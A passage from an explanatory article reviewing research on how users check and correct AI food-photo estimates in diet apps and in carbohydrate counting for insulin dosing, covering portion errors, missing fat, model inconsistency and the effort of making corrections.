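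Some portion changes helped. All ten corrected records of the pork chop meal came within 10% of its true energy, excluding drinks, compared with none before correction. The corrected totals also distinguished large meals from small ones better. Differences in true energy accounted for 27% of the variation in the corrected totals, but almost none of the variation in the app's. The sample is small, and a few very wrong portions can dominate an average. Still, the woman at lunch has more reason to trust herself on the almond milk than on the grams of rice.

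Checking will catch a plainly absurd portion estimate, but replacing a merely doubtful one with a guess in cups can make the record worse, as it did with the wild rice. This complicates common advice such as that of Juliana Chen, a dietitian at the University of Sydney, who urged users in comments carried by the science news site Scimex "to always double-check that the portion size detected matches what you ate".

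### Choosing from three names

If users are better at naming foods than estimating portions, an app could make names easy to confirm. *Automatic Image Recognition Meal Reporting Among Young Adults* (Sahoo, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) tested one way of doing this in a Taiwanese university cafeteria. The study randomly assigned 42 students to two versions of an app, and each student reported two meals of five dishes.

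In the image version, the student photographed the whole meal and the app put a white dot over each dish it recognised. Tapping a dot showed up to three possible names, and the dot turned green once the student chose one. If the right name wasn't there, the student drew a box around the dish and said its name aloud. The other version had no image recognition, and students spoke the name and details of every dish.

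The image group reported 86% of dishes correctly (189 of 220), compared with 68% (136 of 200) for the voice group. A report counted as correct only if the ingredients and cooking method were right, regardless of portion size. The image group was also faster, averaging 12.4 seconds per dish compared with 16.3.

Most of the time saved came from simple dishes. Steamed rice took about 2 seconds with image recognition and 14 with voice. For dishes with three ingredients, such as cauliflower with carrot and black fungus, both groups took 19.8 seconds, although the image group was more accurate (86% against 63%). Much of this is probably due to the design, because students can choose the right name with one tap if it is on the list but otherwise have to read the wrong names before dictating the right one. Times varied more than twice as much in the image group as in the voice group. The image group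 got stir-fried broccoli wrong in all four attempts, which took an average of 20 seconds each.

The image group's times don't include uploading the photo or waiting for the results, because the clock started when the student tapped a dish. The researchers had also told the students that speed mattered, which may have discouraged careful checking. Pandemic restrictions kept the sample below the planned 52, so Sahoo and colleagues advise caution.

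The larger problem is that the trial had no arm without confirmation. Every student in the image group had to choose or speak a name, so the trial shows that image recognition with confirmation did better than dictation, but not whether confirmation improved on the model's first suggestion. If that suggestion was right for 70% of dishes, choosing from the list and speaking the missing names added 16 percentage points, but the students made the record less accurate if it was right for 90%.

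### Thirty grams of missing fat

In 2026, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested uncorrected photo estimates from four popular apps (MyFitnessPal, LoseIt!, CalAI and Appediet) using standardised photos of 102 meals. The meals came from a metabolic kitchen, a research kitchen that weighs ingredients to a tenth of a gram, according to Nutritional Outlook's *Study Finds Popular AI Calorie-Tracking Apps Underestimate Meal Energy* (2026).

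HealthDay (2026) reports that the apps underestimated energy by 250 to 345 kcal and fat by about 30 g on average. At 9 kcal per gram, the missing fat accounts for about 270 kcal, most or all of the shortfall. The apps estimated carbohydrate, which matters for insulin dosing, more consistently. Aaron Hengist, one of the researchers, directed his warning at people who use such apps "without adjusting the portions or entering the amounts of food". The NIH team didn't test whether making those adjustments would correct the total.

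It is doubtful that users would notice 30 grams of missing fat, which is a little over two tablespoons of oil. A meal might contain it as butter on the vegetables, dressing on the salad and oil in the pan, so the app could name every visible food correctly and still miss it. As with the oil in the example lunch, the user would see no incorrect entry to reject. Someone who had poured the oil herself might notice the omission, especially if the app asked, but someone eating in a restaurant would have little information to judge by. Most people also lack the practice needed to notice that a plate has 800 kcal instead of 530.

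The CALO mama results are somewhat encouraging. The staff hadn't seen any oil go into the pan, yet their corrections raised average fat from 16.7 g to 19.1 g, close to the true 18.6 g. This is probably because a database entry for a cooked dish includes the fat in its standard recipe, so choosing the right dish adds a reasonable amount of oil. This works if the cook more or less follows the recipe, as the CALO mama cooks did. It would work less well for high-fat ketogenic meals. In a further analysis of more than 200 meals, the NIH researchers found that the apps were less accurate on these. The initial fat error in the CALO mama study was also only about 2 g, so the staff had much less to correct.

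A general reminder to add some fat wouldn't solve the problem either, because photo estimates can also be too high, and adding fat would make those records worse. *Accuracy of AI-Based Nutrient Estimation from Standardized Hospital Meal Images* (2026) compared ten AI tools with ten dietitians on photos of 15 Japanese hospital meals. The three best tools, which included older models such as ChatGPT-4o, overestimated fat by 24% to 30% on average. The dietitians' average error from the same photos was under 5%. The paper suggests that the tools may have assumed ordinary recipes, which use more fat than hospital kitchens do, whereas the dietitians knew how hospitals cook. With Li's newer models, the average error in a day's fat ranged from 12% too low to 18% too high.

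A more specific prompt might do better. *Open-KNEAD* (2026) has a model look at the list of visible foods and add the oil, butter, sauces or sugar that such a meal usually contains, with an amount in grams, but add nothing to raw or plain foods. If an app showed that guess to the user, the courgettes at lunch would come with a line for cooking oil, which she could change or delete. She would not have to notice the omission herself, but she might also accept an invented 10 g of oil on vegetables that she had steamed. None of these studies measured how often users would overlook a missing ingredient or accept an invented one.

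### Mixed dishes and other cuisines

Correctly naming a dish leaves more unresolved when the dish has many ingredients. Li, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality and Comparative Validity of Manual Food Logging*, photographed 22 foods and drinks from Western and Asian diets and uploaded the pictures to seven apps. The best app, MyFitnessPal, identified 38 of 39 food components (97%), while the two weakest each identified 18 (46%).

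The scoring rule partly explains the high scores. If an app recognised bibimbap, a Korean rice dish, the researchers gave it credit for all six main components, including the spinach and the chilli paste. But the dish's name gives little information about the proportions of rice, vegetables and sauce in a particular bowl, or about what the cook added. The apps were much less accurate at estimating energy than at identifying foods. MyFitnessPal's figure for eggs on toast with butter was 35% too low because it left out the butter. The University of Sydney's *AI food tracking apps need improvement to address accuracy, cultural diversity* (2024) reports that apps overestimated the energy in beef pho by 49% and underestimated it in pearl milk tea by up to 76%.

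A user who knows the cuisine could notice that an app had mistaken one noodle soup for another, but whether she could fix the entry depends on the app's food database. Li, Yin and colleagues also had researchers with nutrition training enter three-day menus by hand in 16 apps, without using photos. Compared with the reference records, the apps on average underestimated the Asian menu by 1,520 kJ (about 363 kcal) a day and overestimated the Western menu by 1,040 kJ (about 249 kcal) a day. Many popular apps draw on a US government food table with few Asian dishes, and an app may list pad thai only as one standard takeaway box. Someone who ate a small bowl of a homemade version could still have no correct entry to choose, even if they knew exactly what was wrong.

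This limits the repair rate no matter how attentive the user is. It may also help explain why correction worked so well in CALO mama, whose dietitians built its list from Japanese recipe books, Japanese food tables and the products of about 450 manufacturers and restaurants. The same staff would probably have done worse with an American database.

### Mistakes made with the camera

All these corrections depend on a usable photo, and people in a hurry to eat take less care with their photos than the researchers did. The NIH and hospital teams used standardised photos, and the Sydney researchers held the phone 30 cm from each dish at a 45-degree angle under controlled lighting.

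*The Human Factor in Automated Image-Based Nutrition Apps* (Vasiloglou, van der Horst and colleagues, 2021) examined what goes wrong when people photograph their meals. The researchers asked 48 adults in Switzerland to photograph everything they ate and drank for 24 hours with goFOOD Lite, a research app. Each recording consisted of two pictures from different angles, with a credit-card-sized reference card beside the food so that software could later use the card's known size to calculate the food's volume. Participants received in-person instruction, written directions and a demonstration video, and the app did not allow pictures at the wrong angle.

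Even so, the researchers had to discard 60 of 468 recordings of unpackaged food (12.8%), and 25 of the 48 participants made at least one mistake. In 19 of the discarded recordings, the only problem was the card, which was missing, partly out of view, upside down, on top of the plate or the wrong kind, or had moved between the two pictures. Another 8 cut off part of the plate, and 17 combined several faults. The remaining 16 included 3 with a hand or other obstacle in the way, as well as 7 test pictures and 2 file errors, which are little evidence of how people photograph meals. The researchers found no significant link between making mistakes and age, sex or technical knowledge, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

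Some photos had no technical fault but were still useless for measuring food. Participants photographed closed packets and opaque bottles, which hid both the food and the amount. Also, 51 of the 529 recordings had no matching recording from before or after the meal, so nobody could tell from the photos how much the person had eaten.

Apps that don't need a reference card avoid the largest group of these mistakes but lose a reliable guide to scale. No app can measure rice that is outside the picture, and a confirmation screen doesn't fix this. The user can name the food from memory, but if she also enters the grams, the record depends on the kind of portion guess that went so wrong with the wild rice. Vasiloglou and colleagues recommend checking the image automatically when the user takes it and asking for another if something is missing. Before she eats, she can still move her hand or include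 the whole plate.

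## Confirming a carbohydrate estimate before an insulin dose

A wrong portion estimate makes a food diary inaccurate. If someone with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, uses the same estimate to calculate a dose, they can take the wrong amount of insulin within a minute.

### From grams to units

Dose calculators rely on two personal settings. The insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers, and the insulin sensitivity factor is how far one unit lowers glucose. Velombe, Bayraktar and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation*, give the arithmetic for AIDCARE, a Turkish platform that estimates a meal from a photo and suggests a dose:

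dose = carbohydrate ÷ ratio + (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ sensitivity factor

The second part counts as zero if glucose is already below target.

Suppose a woman needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers her glucose by 2 mmol/L. She is about to eat 60 g, her glucose is 8 mmol/L and she wants it to be 6. She needs 6 units for the food and 1 for the correction, or 7 in all. If the app estimates 100 g and she doesn't notice the error, it suggests 11. The 4 extra units would bring her glucose about 8 mmol/L lower than intended, which gives a calculated value below zero. In practice she would develop severe hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose, which can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness) unless she ate roughly another 40 g of carbohydrate in time.

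An underestimate of 40 g would leave her at about 14 mmol/L, which is too high, but she can correct it later with more insulin. She can't remove insulin she has already injected, so an overestimate of 40 g is more dangerous than an underestimate of the same size.

The estimate for the lunch with the almond milk erred in the safer direction. At these settings, missing 17 g of carbohydrate would leave her dose 1.7 units of insulin too low and her glucose about 3.4 mmol/L too high. If she corrected only the milk, her glucose would be about 5 mmol/L too high.

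Many people now use automated insulin delivery, in which a pump adjusts its background insulin every few minutes based on readings from a glucose sensor. Most of these systems still need the user to enter carbohydrates before a meal. If the meal dose is too large, the pump can partly offset it by cutting the background insulin, but it can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

### Guessing at canteen plates

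To approve or reject a carbohydrate estimate of 100 g, the user needs some idea of the right answer. *Carbohydrate Estimation Accuracy of Two Commercially Available Smartphone Applications* (Baumgartner, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate people's own estimates are. At a hospital in Bern, 53 people with type 1 diabetes estimated by eye the carbohydrates in canteen meals that researchers had weighed. Each person estimated two meals in three sizes without help, then used the app SNAQ for one meal and Calorie Mama for the other.

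| | Average error | As a percentage | Average bias | Errors over 10 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 21.0 g | 71.0% | 15.7 g too high | 45.0% |
| Calorie Mama | 24.0 g | 81.2% | 13.6 g too high | 60.4% |
| SNAQ | 13.1 g | 44.3% | 1.8 g too low | 37.7% |

The percentages look alarming partly because the plates were small, with an average of 29 g of carbohydrate. At the settings above, the average error would be about 2 units for people and 1.3 for SNAQ. SNAQ's advantage over both was statistically significant. (The abstract prints "P > .05", apparently a slip, since the full text gives 0.017 and 0.003.)

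SNAQ's 44.3% error reflects both the model and the user. Both apps suggest foods and ask the user to confirm them. SNAQ then measures the volume with the phone's depth sensor, while Calorie Mama has the user adjust a standard portion. SNAQ had about half the error of Calorie Mama. The apps differ in other ways, including their food databases, but this fits the Openfit result, where users were much better at correcting names than portions. Error also depends on the meal. In an earlier test with simpler food, in which researchers corrected any misidentified items, SNAQ's average error was only 14.8%.

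People's carbohydrate estimates can err in either direction. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people overestimated 49% of meals with less than 30 g of carbohydrate and underestimated 64% of those with 60 g or more. So when a user thinks the app's figure for a big plate of pasta is too high, the app may be right.

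An accurate figure can also produce a wrong dose. Suppose the woman always counts 50% too high, and her clinic has adjusted her ratio to 1 unit per 15 of her grams. She counts a 60 g meal as 90 g and gets 6 units, which is correct. If an app gives the true 60 g and she accepts it, she gets only 4 units. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may matter less than erratic ones for this reason. In their study, 77% of participants were more consistent than SNAQ's average, though the overall difference wasn't significant. Someone who switches to a more accurate app may need a new ratio.

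These findings do not show how often users would notice a wrong estimate, because participants never had to judge whether a figure on a screen was wrong. A person whose own estimates are typically off by 21 g could still recognise that 484 g is absurd.

### Three weeks with SNAQ

*App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes* (Piazza, Laesser and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the same hospital that tested whether such an app improves glucose control. The 44 participating adults already used automated insulin delivery, and most had good control at the start. For three weeks, half used SNAQ and half managed meals as usual.

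SNAQ was not connected to the pumps, so participants photographed the meal, read the estimate, decided on a number and typed it into the pump's calculator. Accepting the estimate took as much typing as changing it. If the estimate had been pre-filled and needed only a button press to confirm, more people would probably have accepted it.

| Change from baseline | SNAQ | Control | Difference, adjusted for baseline (95% CI) |
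|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range, whole day (points) | +3.9 | −2.4 | 6.6 (2.9 to 10.3) |
| Time in range, three hours after meals (points) | +6.4 | −7.6 | 13.4 (6.2 to 20.7) |
| Carbohydrate entered (g per day) | +12.0 | −0.2 | 12.9 (−1.9 to 27.7) |

A gain of 6.6 percentage points is about an hour and a half more time in range each day. Average glucose was also 0.5 mmol/L lower, with no significant change in time with low glucose or in total insulin. No one had severe hypoglycaemia.

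Yet participants followed SNAQ's figure in only 19.2% of cases. They entered less in 47.2% and more in the remaining third or so. Many entries differed from the app's by over 20 g. Neither the size nor the direction of these differences significantly affected glucose after the meal.

The app didn't teach people to estimate carbohydrates, since neither group improved on a quiz of 16 meal photos. The benefit didn't last either. After SNAQ users stopped (the control group had its own three weeks with the app later), their time in range was 0.5 points lower than before they started, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

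Participants used SNAQ for about four meals in ten, and less as the weeks went on. Only 10 of 41 thought their glucose had improved, 17 noticed inaccurate estimates, and participants reported no change in the burden of counting carbohydrates. When use became optional, 5 of 39 opened the app at least once in three weeks. One reason for the low use may be that 34 participants had needed a second phone with a depth sensor.

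### Was it attention?

Piazza and colleagues suggest that SNAQ helped by making people think about the meal and the dose, regardless of how accurate its estimates were. This would explain why people could ignore the number and still benefit, why they didn't get better at estimating, and why the benefit disappeared when they stopped using the app. Glucose was also better after meals with SNAQ than after meals without it, but participants chose which meals to photograph, and the ones they skipped, such as a dinner out with friends, may have been harder to manage.

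The lack of a relation between deviation and glucose is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody knew how much carbohydrate the meals contained. If SNAQ shows 80 g and the user enters 60 g, the trial would record the same 20 g deviation whether the meal contains 60 g, which makes her entry correct, or 80 g, which makes it 20 g too low. If users mostly changed wrong figures and brought them closer to the true amount, large deviations would do no more harm than small ones, and the accuracy of the entries would explain the result. The pumps also compensate for some errors, which makes any effect of accuracy harder to detect.

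The trial was also open-label, so participants knew whether they had the app. People given a new tool and asked to use it twice a day may pay more attention to their diabetes overall, and a reminder or a notebook might have the same effect. To separate the effects, a trial would need a group that photographed its meals without seeing any carbohydrate figure.

The control group's decline accounts for more than a third of the unadjusted difference in time in range over the whole day, and more than half of the difference after meals. The comparison allows for causes that would have affected both groups, such as a holiday season or fading enthusiasm for the study. The decline is a problem if something affected only the controls, such as disappointment at having to wait for the app. Chance could also have contributed, and so could the pumps, because eight people in the SNAQ group used a system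 called Control-IQ, compared with one in the control group.

Earlier dosing is one possible explanation. Users have to photograph a meal before eating it, and Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues note that glucose control after meals is much better when insulin is taken beforehand. If SNAQ merely prompted people to dose a few minutes earlier, glucose could improve with no change in total insulin, carbohydrate entries or skill. The trial's endpoints did not include dose timing, so this is a guess.

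The trial is reasonable evidence that using SNAQ helped these people for three weeks, but it gives little evidence of why and can't show that they caught the app's errors.

Other trials are inconclusive. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, reviewed 11 randomised trials and judged five to be at high risk of bias and the other six to raise some concerns. One was a three-month pilot of iSpy, a carbohydrate-counting app, with 46 people aged 10 to 17. Unlike SNAQ's users, iSpy's users ended up with smaller counting errors than the control group (27% against 38%). Their average glucose, measured by the HbA1c blood test, was also better, but here too the controls had got worse. In another trial, of software that recommends doses, users often didn't take the recommended amount, and glucose didn't improve.

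### One answer out of five hundred

SNAQ calculates grams of carbohydrate from a measured volume. Many newer apps instead send the photo to a general-purpose model, which may return a different figure each time. The diabetes technology site Diabettech tested four models for *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* (2026), sending each of 13 meal photos to each model more than 500 times, or 26,904 queries in total. It used a slightly modified prompt from an open-source insulin delivery app and ran the models at their lowest randomness setting.

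The most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, typically varied by 2.4% around its own average, and the least consistent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers for a photo of paella ranged from 55 g to 484 g, a difference of 42.9 units of insulin at 1 unit per 10 g. One user is unlikely to see a difference that large, because it is between the two most extreme of 500 answers. Diabettech also looked at individual answers for the five meals with the most reliable carbohydrate values. For these meals, 37% of GPT-5.4's answers would have made the dose wrong by more than 2 units, and 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's would have made it wrong by more than 5. None of Claude's answers would have made it wrong by more than 2 units.

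A user who photographs her paella once sees only one of these answers. If it is 100 g, she can't tell from the screen whether the model nearly always gives about 100 g or whether its next answer would have been 60 g. She may reject 484 g because no plate holds that much carbohydrate, but an estimate that is 40 g too high looks as plausible as a correct one.

The models' confidence scores had almost no relation to accuracy. Claude's average error was 17.3 g when its confidence score was above 0.85, compared with 9.1 g when the score was lower. An application that used these scores to decide when to ask for confirmation would ask users to check the wrong estimates.

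Querying the model several times works better, and Diabettech recommends three to five queries. An application could do this in the background and ask the user only when the answers disagree. However, agreement between answers is little evidence that they are correct. For a cheese sandwich with 40 g of carbohydrate according to the bread packet, three of the four models consistently estimated about 28 g, and Claude gave almost exactly that figure 510 times.

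Repeating the query also misses the variation that comes from the photo. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, took pairs of photos of the same meal, with a different camera angle or arrangement of dishes, and queried two OpenAI models 60 times per photo. For photos A and B, they split the expected squared difference between one answer for each into three parts:

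(average for A − average for B)² + variance of A + variance of B

Suppose a model averages 60 g for a photo from above and 72 g for one from the side, with a standard deviation of 5 g for each. The typical difference between one answer from each photo is √(144 + 25 + 25), or about 13.9 g. Averaging five answers per photo cuts each variance from 25 to 5, but the typical difference only falls to 12.4 g. Most of the remaining difference comes from the change of angle, so the user has to take a second picture to find it. Newer models aren't necessarily more consistent. GPT-5.1 varied more than the older GPT-4o, mainly because it reacted more strongly to changes in the photo. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the answers with true values, so their results concern only consistency.

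*DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models* (Street, 2026), written for a British diabetes technology network, advises people to check AI-generated information against "reliable real-world data" and warns that general-purpose models can't safely recommend insulin doses. For the sandwich, the packet provides such data, giving 20 g per slice. For the rice, people at home could weigh the portion. They need a source like these because rereading the number on the screen can't show whether it is right.

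### Holding back the dose

Some applications withhold the dose until the user has confirmed the inputs used to calculate it. In AIDCARE, one model identifies the food and another estimates its weight. The user must accept or correct both before the software calculates the carbohydrate and displays a dose. In the published example, the app identifies white beans, estimates their weight at 150 g, calculates 14.87 g of carbohydrate and suggests 2 units of insulin.

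This order is better than asking "Is 14.87 g right?", because a person who can't judge the carbohydrate can still see that the beans are chickpeas. The weight is harder to judge by eye. AIDCARE's average weight error in testing was about 12 g, and Velombe and colleagues calculate that a 15 g error changes the carbohydrate by only 1 to 5 g. They cite uncertainty about portions as a reason for mandatory confirmation, but a user who replaces 150 g with her own guess could easily be further off, and the software then keeps only her figure instead of combining the two. Her guess might help more on a plate of mixed food, where the model may be much less accurate, but the tests included few such meals. The team has not yet reported any effect on patients' glucose.

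AIDCARE's formulas also include a maximum dose set by the clinician. This limit would block the 48 units that the worst paella estimate implies, even if the user was too tired to notice the error. It probably wouldn't block 11 units instead of 7, so she would still have to catch plausible errors herself.

Petit Cactus, a Canadian app for young people, also includes a check before the dose. *Designing a Carbohydrate Counting App for Young Adults With Type 1 Diabetes* (Housni, Shulkin and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 users over four rounds of design. From the third round, the app showed users their glucose level and ratios and made them confirm their entries before it calculated anything. Participants worried about relying too much on automation and wanted to be able to verify and override the result. Users can check their glucose level against their sensor and their ratios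 against what their clinic prescribed. Portions are harder to check, and participants still had trouble estimating quantities after the redesign. The study tested whether people could use the app and did not measure whether they caught errors.

### Asking something easier, or nothing

If people can't judge grams, an app could ask whether the meal is small, medium or large. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* (Laesser, Piazza and colleagues, 2024) compared this with carbohydrate counting in 43 people aged 12 to 20. Participants used each method for three months with the same automated system, CamAPS FX. Each participant's own average meal, taken from a three-day record, counted as "medium". A snack was 25% of that, a small meal 50% and a large one 150%.

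Replacing a gram count with four buttons introduces rounding errors, but they are no worse than the errors people already make. If the woman's usual lunch has 55 g, "large" means about 83 g. For her 71 g lunch, that is 12 g too much, while "medium" is 16 g too little. The young people in this trial had an average error of 23 g when they estimated meals from pictures. She also knows whether she has taken more rice than usual, because she only has to compare the plate with her own habits.

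Time in range was 69.9% with the buttons and 70.7% with counting. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.4 points worse to 1.1 points better with the buttons, which ruled out a loss of 5 points, the smallest that the researchers considered clinically important. Other systems gave less favourable results. DiabetesontheNet's *Simplified meal announcement for adolescents using a hybrid closed-loop system* summarises a trial by Petrovski and colleagues on the MiniMed 780G, and Laesser and colleagues describe two further comparisons. The last row of the table comes from *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026), in which half of the participants stopped announcing meals altogether.

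| System and participants | Time in range, simpler method | Time in range, usual meal entry |
|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX, 43 aged 12–20 | 69.9% (four sizes) | 70.7% |
| MiniMed 780G, 34 aged 12–18 | 73.5% (three fixed amounts) | 80.3% |
| Research system, 30 adults | 70.5% (four sizes) | 74.1% |
| DBLG1, 1,958 adults in everyday use | 69.7% (preset sizes) | 70.7% |
| Open-source system, 73 adults | 66% (no announcement) | 69% |

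The 780G trial had the largest gap, and its participants may partly explain it. The researchers had excluded anyone whose counting errors exceeded 20%, so the comparison group was unusually good at counting. The group with fixed amounts also took fewer meal doses, 3.7 a day against 5.1. The gap was still there after a year, with figures of 73% and 80% according to *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery*. Counting grams may be worth the trouble for a teenager who does it well and doesn't mind it. The research system used the same size categories for everyone, whereas CamAPS FX adapted them to the person. The DBLG1 figures compare days on which people chose one method or the other, so they are weaker evidence than a trial.

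The American iLet system doesn't accept carbohydrate estimates in grams. The user says which meal it is and whether it is usual, more than usual or less than usual. *Closed-loop systems* reports that time in range in the iLet's main trial was 65%, compared with 54% in the control group. Because the control group didn't use the iLet, the result shows that the whole system works, but not whether the simpler question makes glucose control worse than entering grams would.

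Simplifying a question doesn't always make it feel easier to answer. In the CamAPS FX trial, choosing a meal size instead of typing a number didn't raise satisfaction, perhaps because it took about as many taps. Participants also needed about 2 more units of insulin a day, most of which the algorithm delivered to make up for meal doses that were too small.

*Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* (2018) describes high glucose after meals as a consistent result of not announcing them. Wilkinson and colleagues' participants did much better without announcements. After 12 weeks of practice with announcements, those who stopped making them had time in range 2.2 percentage points lower than those who continued, after adjustment. The interval ran from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 higher, so the trial found no clear loss, but the result doesn't rule out one that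 would matter. *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026) describes a camp study in which 16 adolescents spent three days each announcing meals in grams, announcing only a rough size, and making no announcement. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% with all three approaches, but the study was too small to detect modest differences.

An application could ask for confirmation at meals but not for snacks. *Glycemic Control, Basal/Bolus Distribution, BMI and Meal Management in Children and Adolescents* cites research on the 780G in which unannounced snacks with less than 20 g of carbohydrate caused only tolerable rises in glucose. Software can also try to detect meals. In a small trial that Wu and colleagues include, a system detected 83% of meals from sensor data, but it took an average of 26 minutes, and about one detection in six was false. After a detection, it would be useful to ask the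 user "Have you just eaten?", since she would almost certainly know.

These results depend on a pump that keeps correcting after the meal. People who inject insulin by hand have no algorithm to make up for a dose that was too small or to cut the background insulin after one that was too large. Piazza and colleagues expect that apps like SNAQ could be especially valuable for these people, but an unnoticed overestimate would also hurt them most.

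## How the effort of correcting changes what users correct

The woman who drank almond milk can still end up with whole milk in her food diary. She may not notice the entry, or she may notice it but not know what to put instead, for example if a friend poured the glass. Or she may know what she drank and decide that fixing the entry isn't worth the effort.

### Noticing, knowing and entering

In the error-rate formula, the detection rate, *d*, covers noticing an error. The repair rate, *r*, covers both knowing the right answer and entering it in the app.

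Accepting the whole milk takes one tap on a button she has to press anyway. To correct it, she has to search the database, choose among several almond milks and enter the amount again, because the new entry may have its own default serving. The correction removes about 8 g of carbohydrate from the record.

Tedious corrections can make users less likely to notice errors, as well as less likely to fix them, because users have less reason to read the list they are asked to confirm if finding a mistake only creates a chore. An error that a user saw and left alone looks the same in the app's logs as one she never saw, so the developer can't tell from the logs which problem to fix.

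### When rejecting an answer means supplying one

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States, using company reports instead of food. Each participant saw ten tables from the reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

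Half of the participants only had to click "incorrect" to reject a figure, while the other half also had to type the correct value. The researchers also randomly varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and randomly offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The results counted only the last seven tables, four of which contained a wrong figure.

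Having to type a value made people reject fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more of the wrong ones, as the researchers had predicted, but also made fewer false corrections. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

Beck and colleagues interpret the result as people avoiding effort. Having to supply a value may also have made people look for it in the table, where some discovered that the AI's figure was right after all. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

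The result applies differently to different entries in a food log. With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy could hold steady only if the false-correction rate fell by more percentage points than the missed-error rate rose. The same changes would make the record more accurate in an app that was right nine times in ten, because it would have far more right entries to protect. This might happen with the rice, where users often replace the model's estimate with a worse guess. But the woman will almost never change the milk from right to wrong, so making it harder to correct only keeps her from fixing errors.

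Some errors were hard to catch for reasons unrelated to typing. Participants caught 82% of misprinted values and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, which they could find by comparing the figure with the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The bonus didn't improve accuracy. Participants may already have been doing their best, or they may have thought they were unlikely to win the small prize, which went only to the top tenth of participants.

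The experiment also linked performance to participants' attitudes to AI, which 1,230 of them had reported in a six-question survey a week earlier. The half of this group with less favourable attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. In the regression, attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. But the researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. In addition, more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours people who tend to doubt the AI. With an app that is right 19 times in 20, the same tendency could make the record less accurate.

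Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the outputs and another correct them. A food app could also separate these steps by putting a "not right" button on each entry. A user could mark a milk entry as doubtful with one tap, then fix it after lunch or leave it for their dietitian to ask about.

One extra click can change what people choose. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) gave volunteers a browser extension that showed them randomly varied cookie banners, which ask permission to track visitors. The extension carried out the volunteers' choices where it could. Moving the "reject all" option into a settings menu reduced rejections by 17.8% on websites the researchers asked volunteers to visit and by 9.4% in their own browsing. Changing the order or colour of the buttons had much smaller effects.

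Extra work can also discourage acceptance. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More people accepted tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. A food app could likewise require a tap for every food, but users would then have to confirm the correct entries too. Cookie choices are also matters of preference. Someone who doesn't much mind being tracked loses little by taking the easy option, so the comparison probably fits a casual calorie counter better than someone about to inject insulin.

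### Describing the mistake instead of fixing it

If entering the correction is the obstacle, the app could enter it for the user. Liu and colleagues, at Emory University, tested this with 30 people from a university community. Each participant corrected records for ten photographed meals, five in MyFitnessPal and five in the team's prototype, NutriCamp. In MyFitnessPal, they searched the database for foods and changed the amounts by hand. In NutriCamp, they could describe the mistake in text or speech, tap a suggested correction, or choose from computer-generated pictures of different portions. The model then rebuilt the record for them to check.

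The researchers planted similar errors for both methods. For example, one record listed dairy milk instead of almond milk, and another left out the oil on cooked squash.

| | Search and edit | Describe and rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, 0–100 (median) | 55.0 | 35.8 |
| Time for five meals (mean) | 318 s | 251 s |
| Clicks for five meals (mean) | 43.7 | 21.4 |
| Energy error per photo (mean) | 103 kcal | 72 kcal |
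| Carbohydrate error per photo (mean) | 11.9 g | 11.7 g |
| Fat error per photo (mean) | 7.0 g | 5.7 g |
| Protein error per photo (mean) | 6.3 g | 6.8 g |

Each meal took about 64 seconds and nine clicks with search and edit, and 50 seconds and four clicks with the prototype. Clicks fell by about half but time by only a fifth, probably because users still had to phrase the request, wait for the model and read the new record. Participants found the prototype less demanding and less frustrating, and 27 of the 30 preferred it.

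Before each meal, participants in the study read a card listing the foods, the ingredients and how the cook had prepared them. They had to judge the portions from the photo, but they already knew which type of milk was correct and could find the error by comparing the record with the card. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about the work of entering a correction, but almost none about whether people would notice the error at home.

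Everyone also used MyFitnessPal before the prototype. Practice at correcting records might have made them faster with the prototype, but they may also have been tired. The study can't separate these effects from the effect of the method. Of the 30 participants, 22 had never used MyFitnessPal. An experienced user with a list of favourite foods would probably be quicker with it, which would narrow the gap.

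The energy result is the hardest to interpret, because the two apps used different food databases and only the prototype had a model reassess the meal. The lower error could have come from something other than the way users made corrections, such as better first estimates of portions. The differences in carbohydrate, fat and protein error were not statistically significant. The average carbohydrate error was about 12 g with either method, which is more than a unit of insulin for someone who needs 1 unit per 10 g. Participants still reported more trust and confidence in the records they made with the prototype.

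### Changes the user didn't ask for

Rebuilding a record can change entries the user never mentioned. When the woman tells the prototype that she drank almond milk, the software sends the photo, the current record and her comment back to the model, which reassesses the whole meal.

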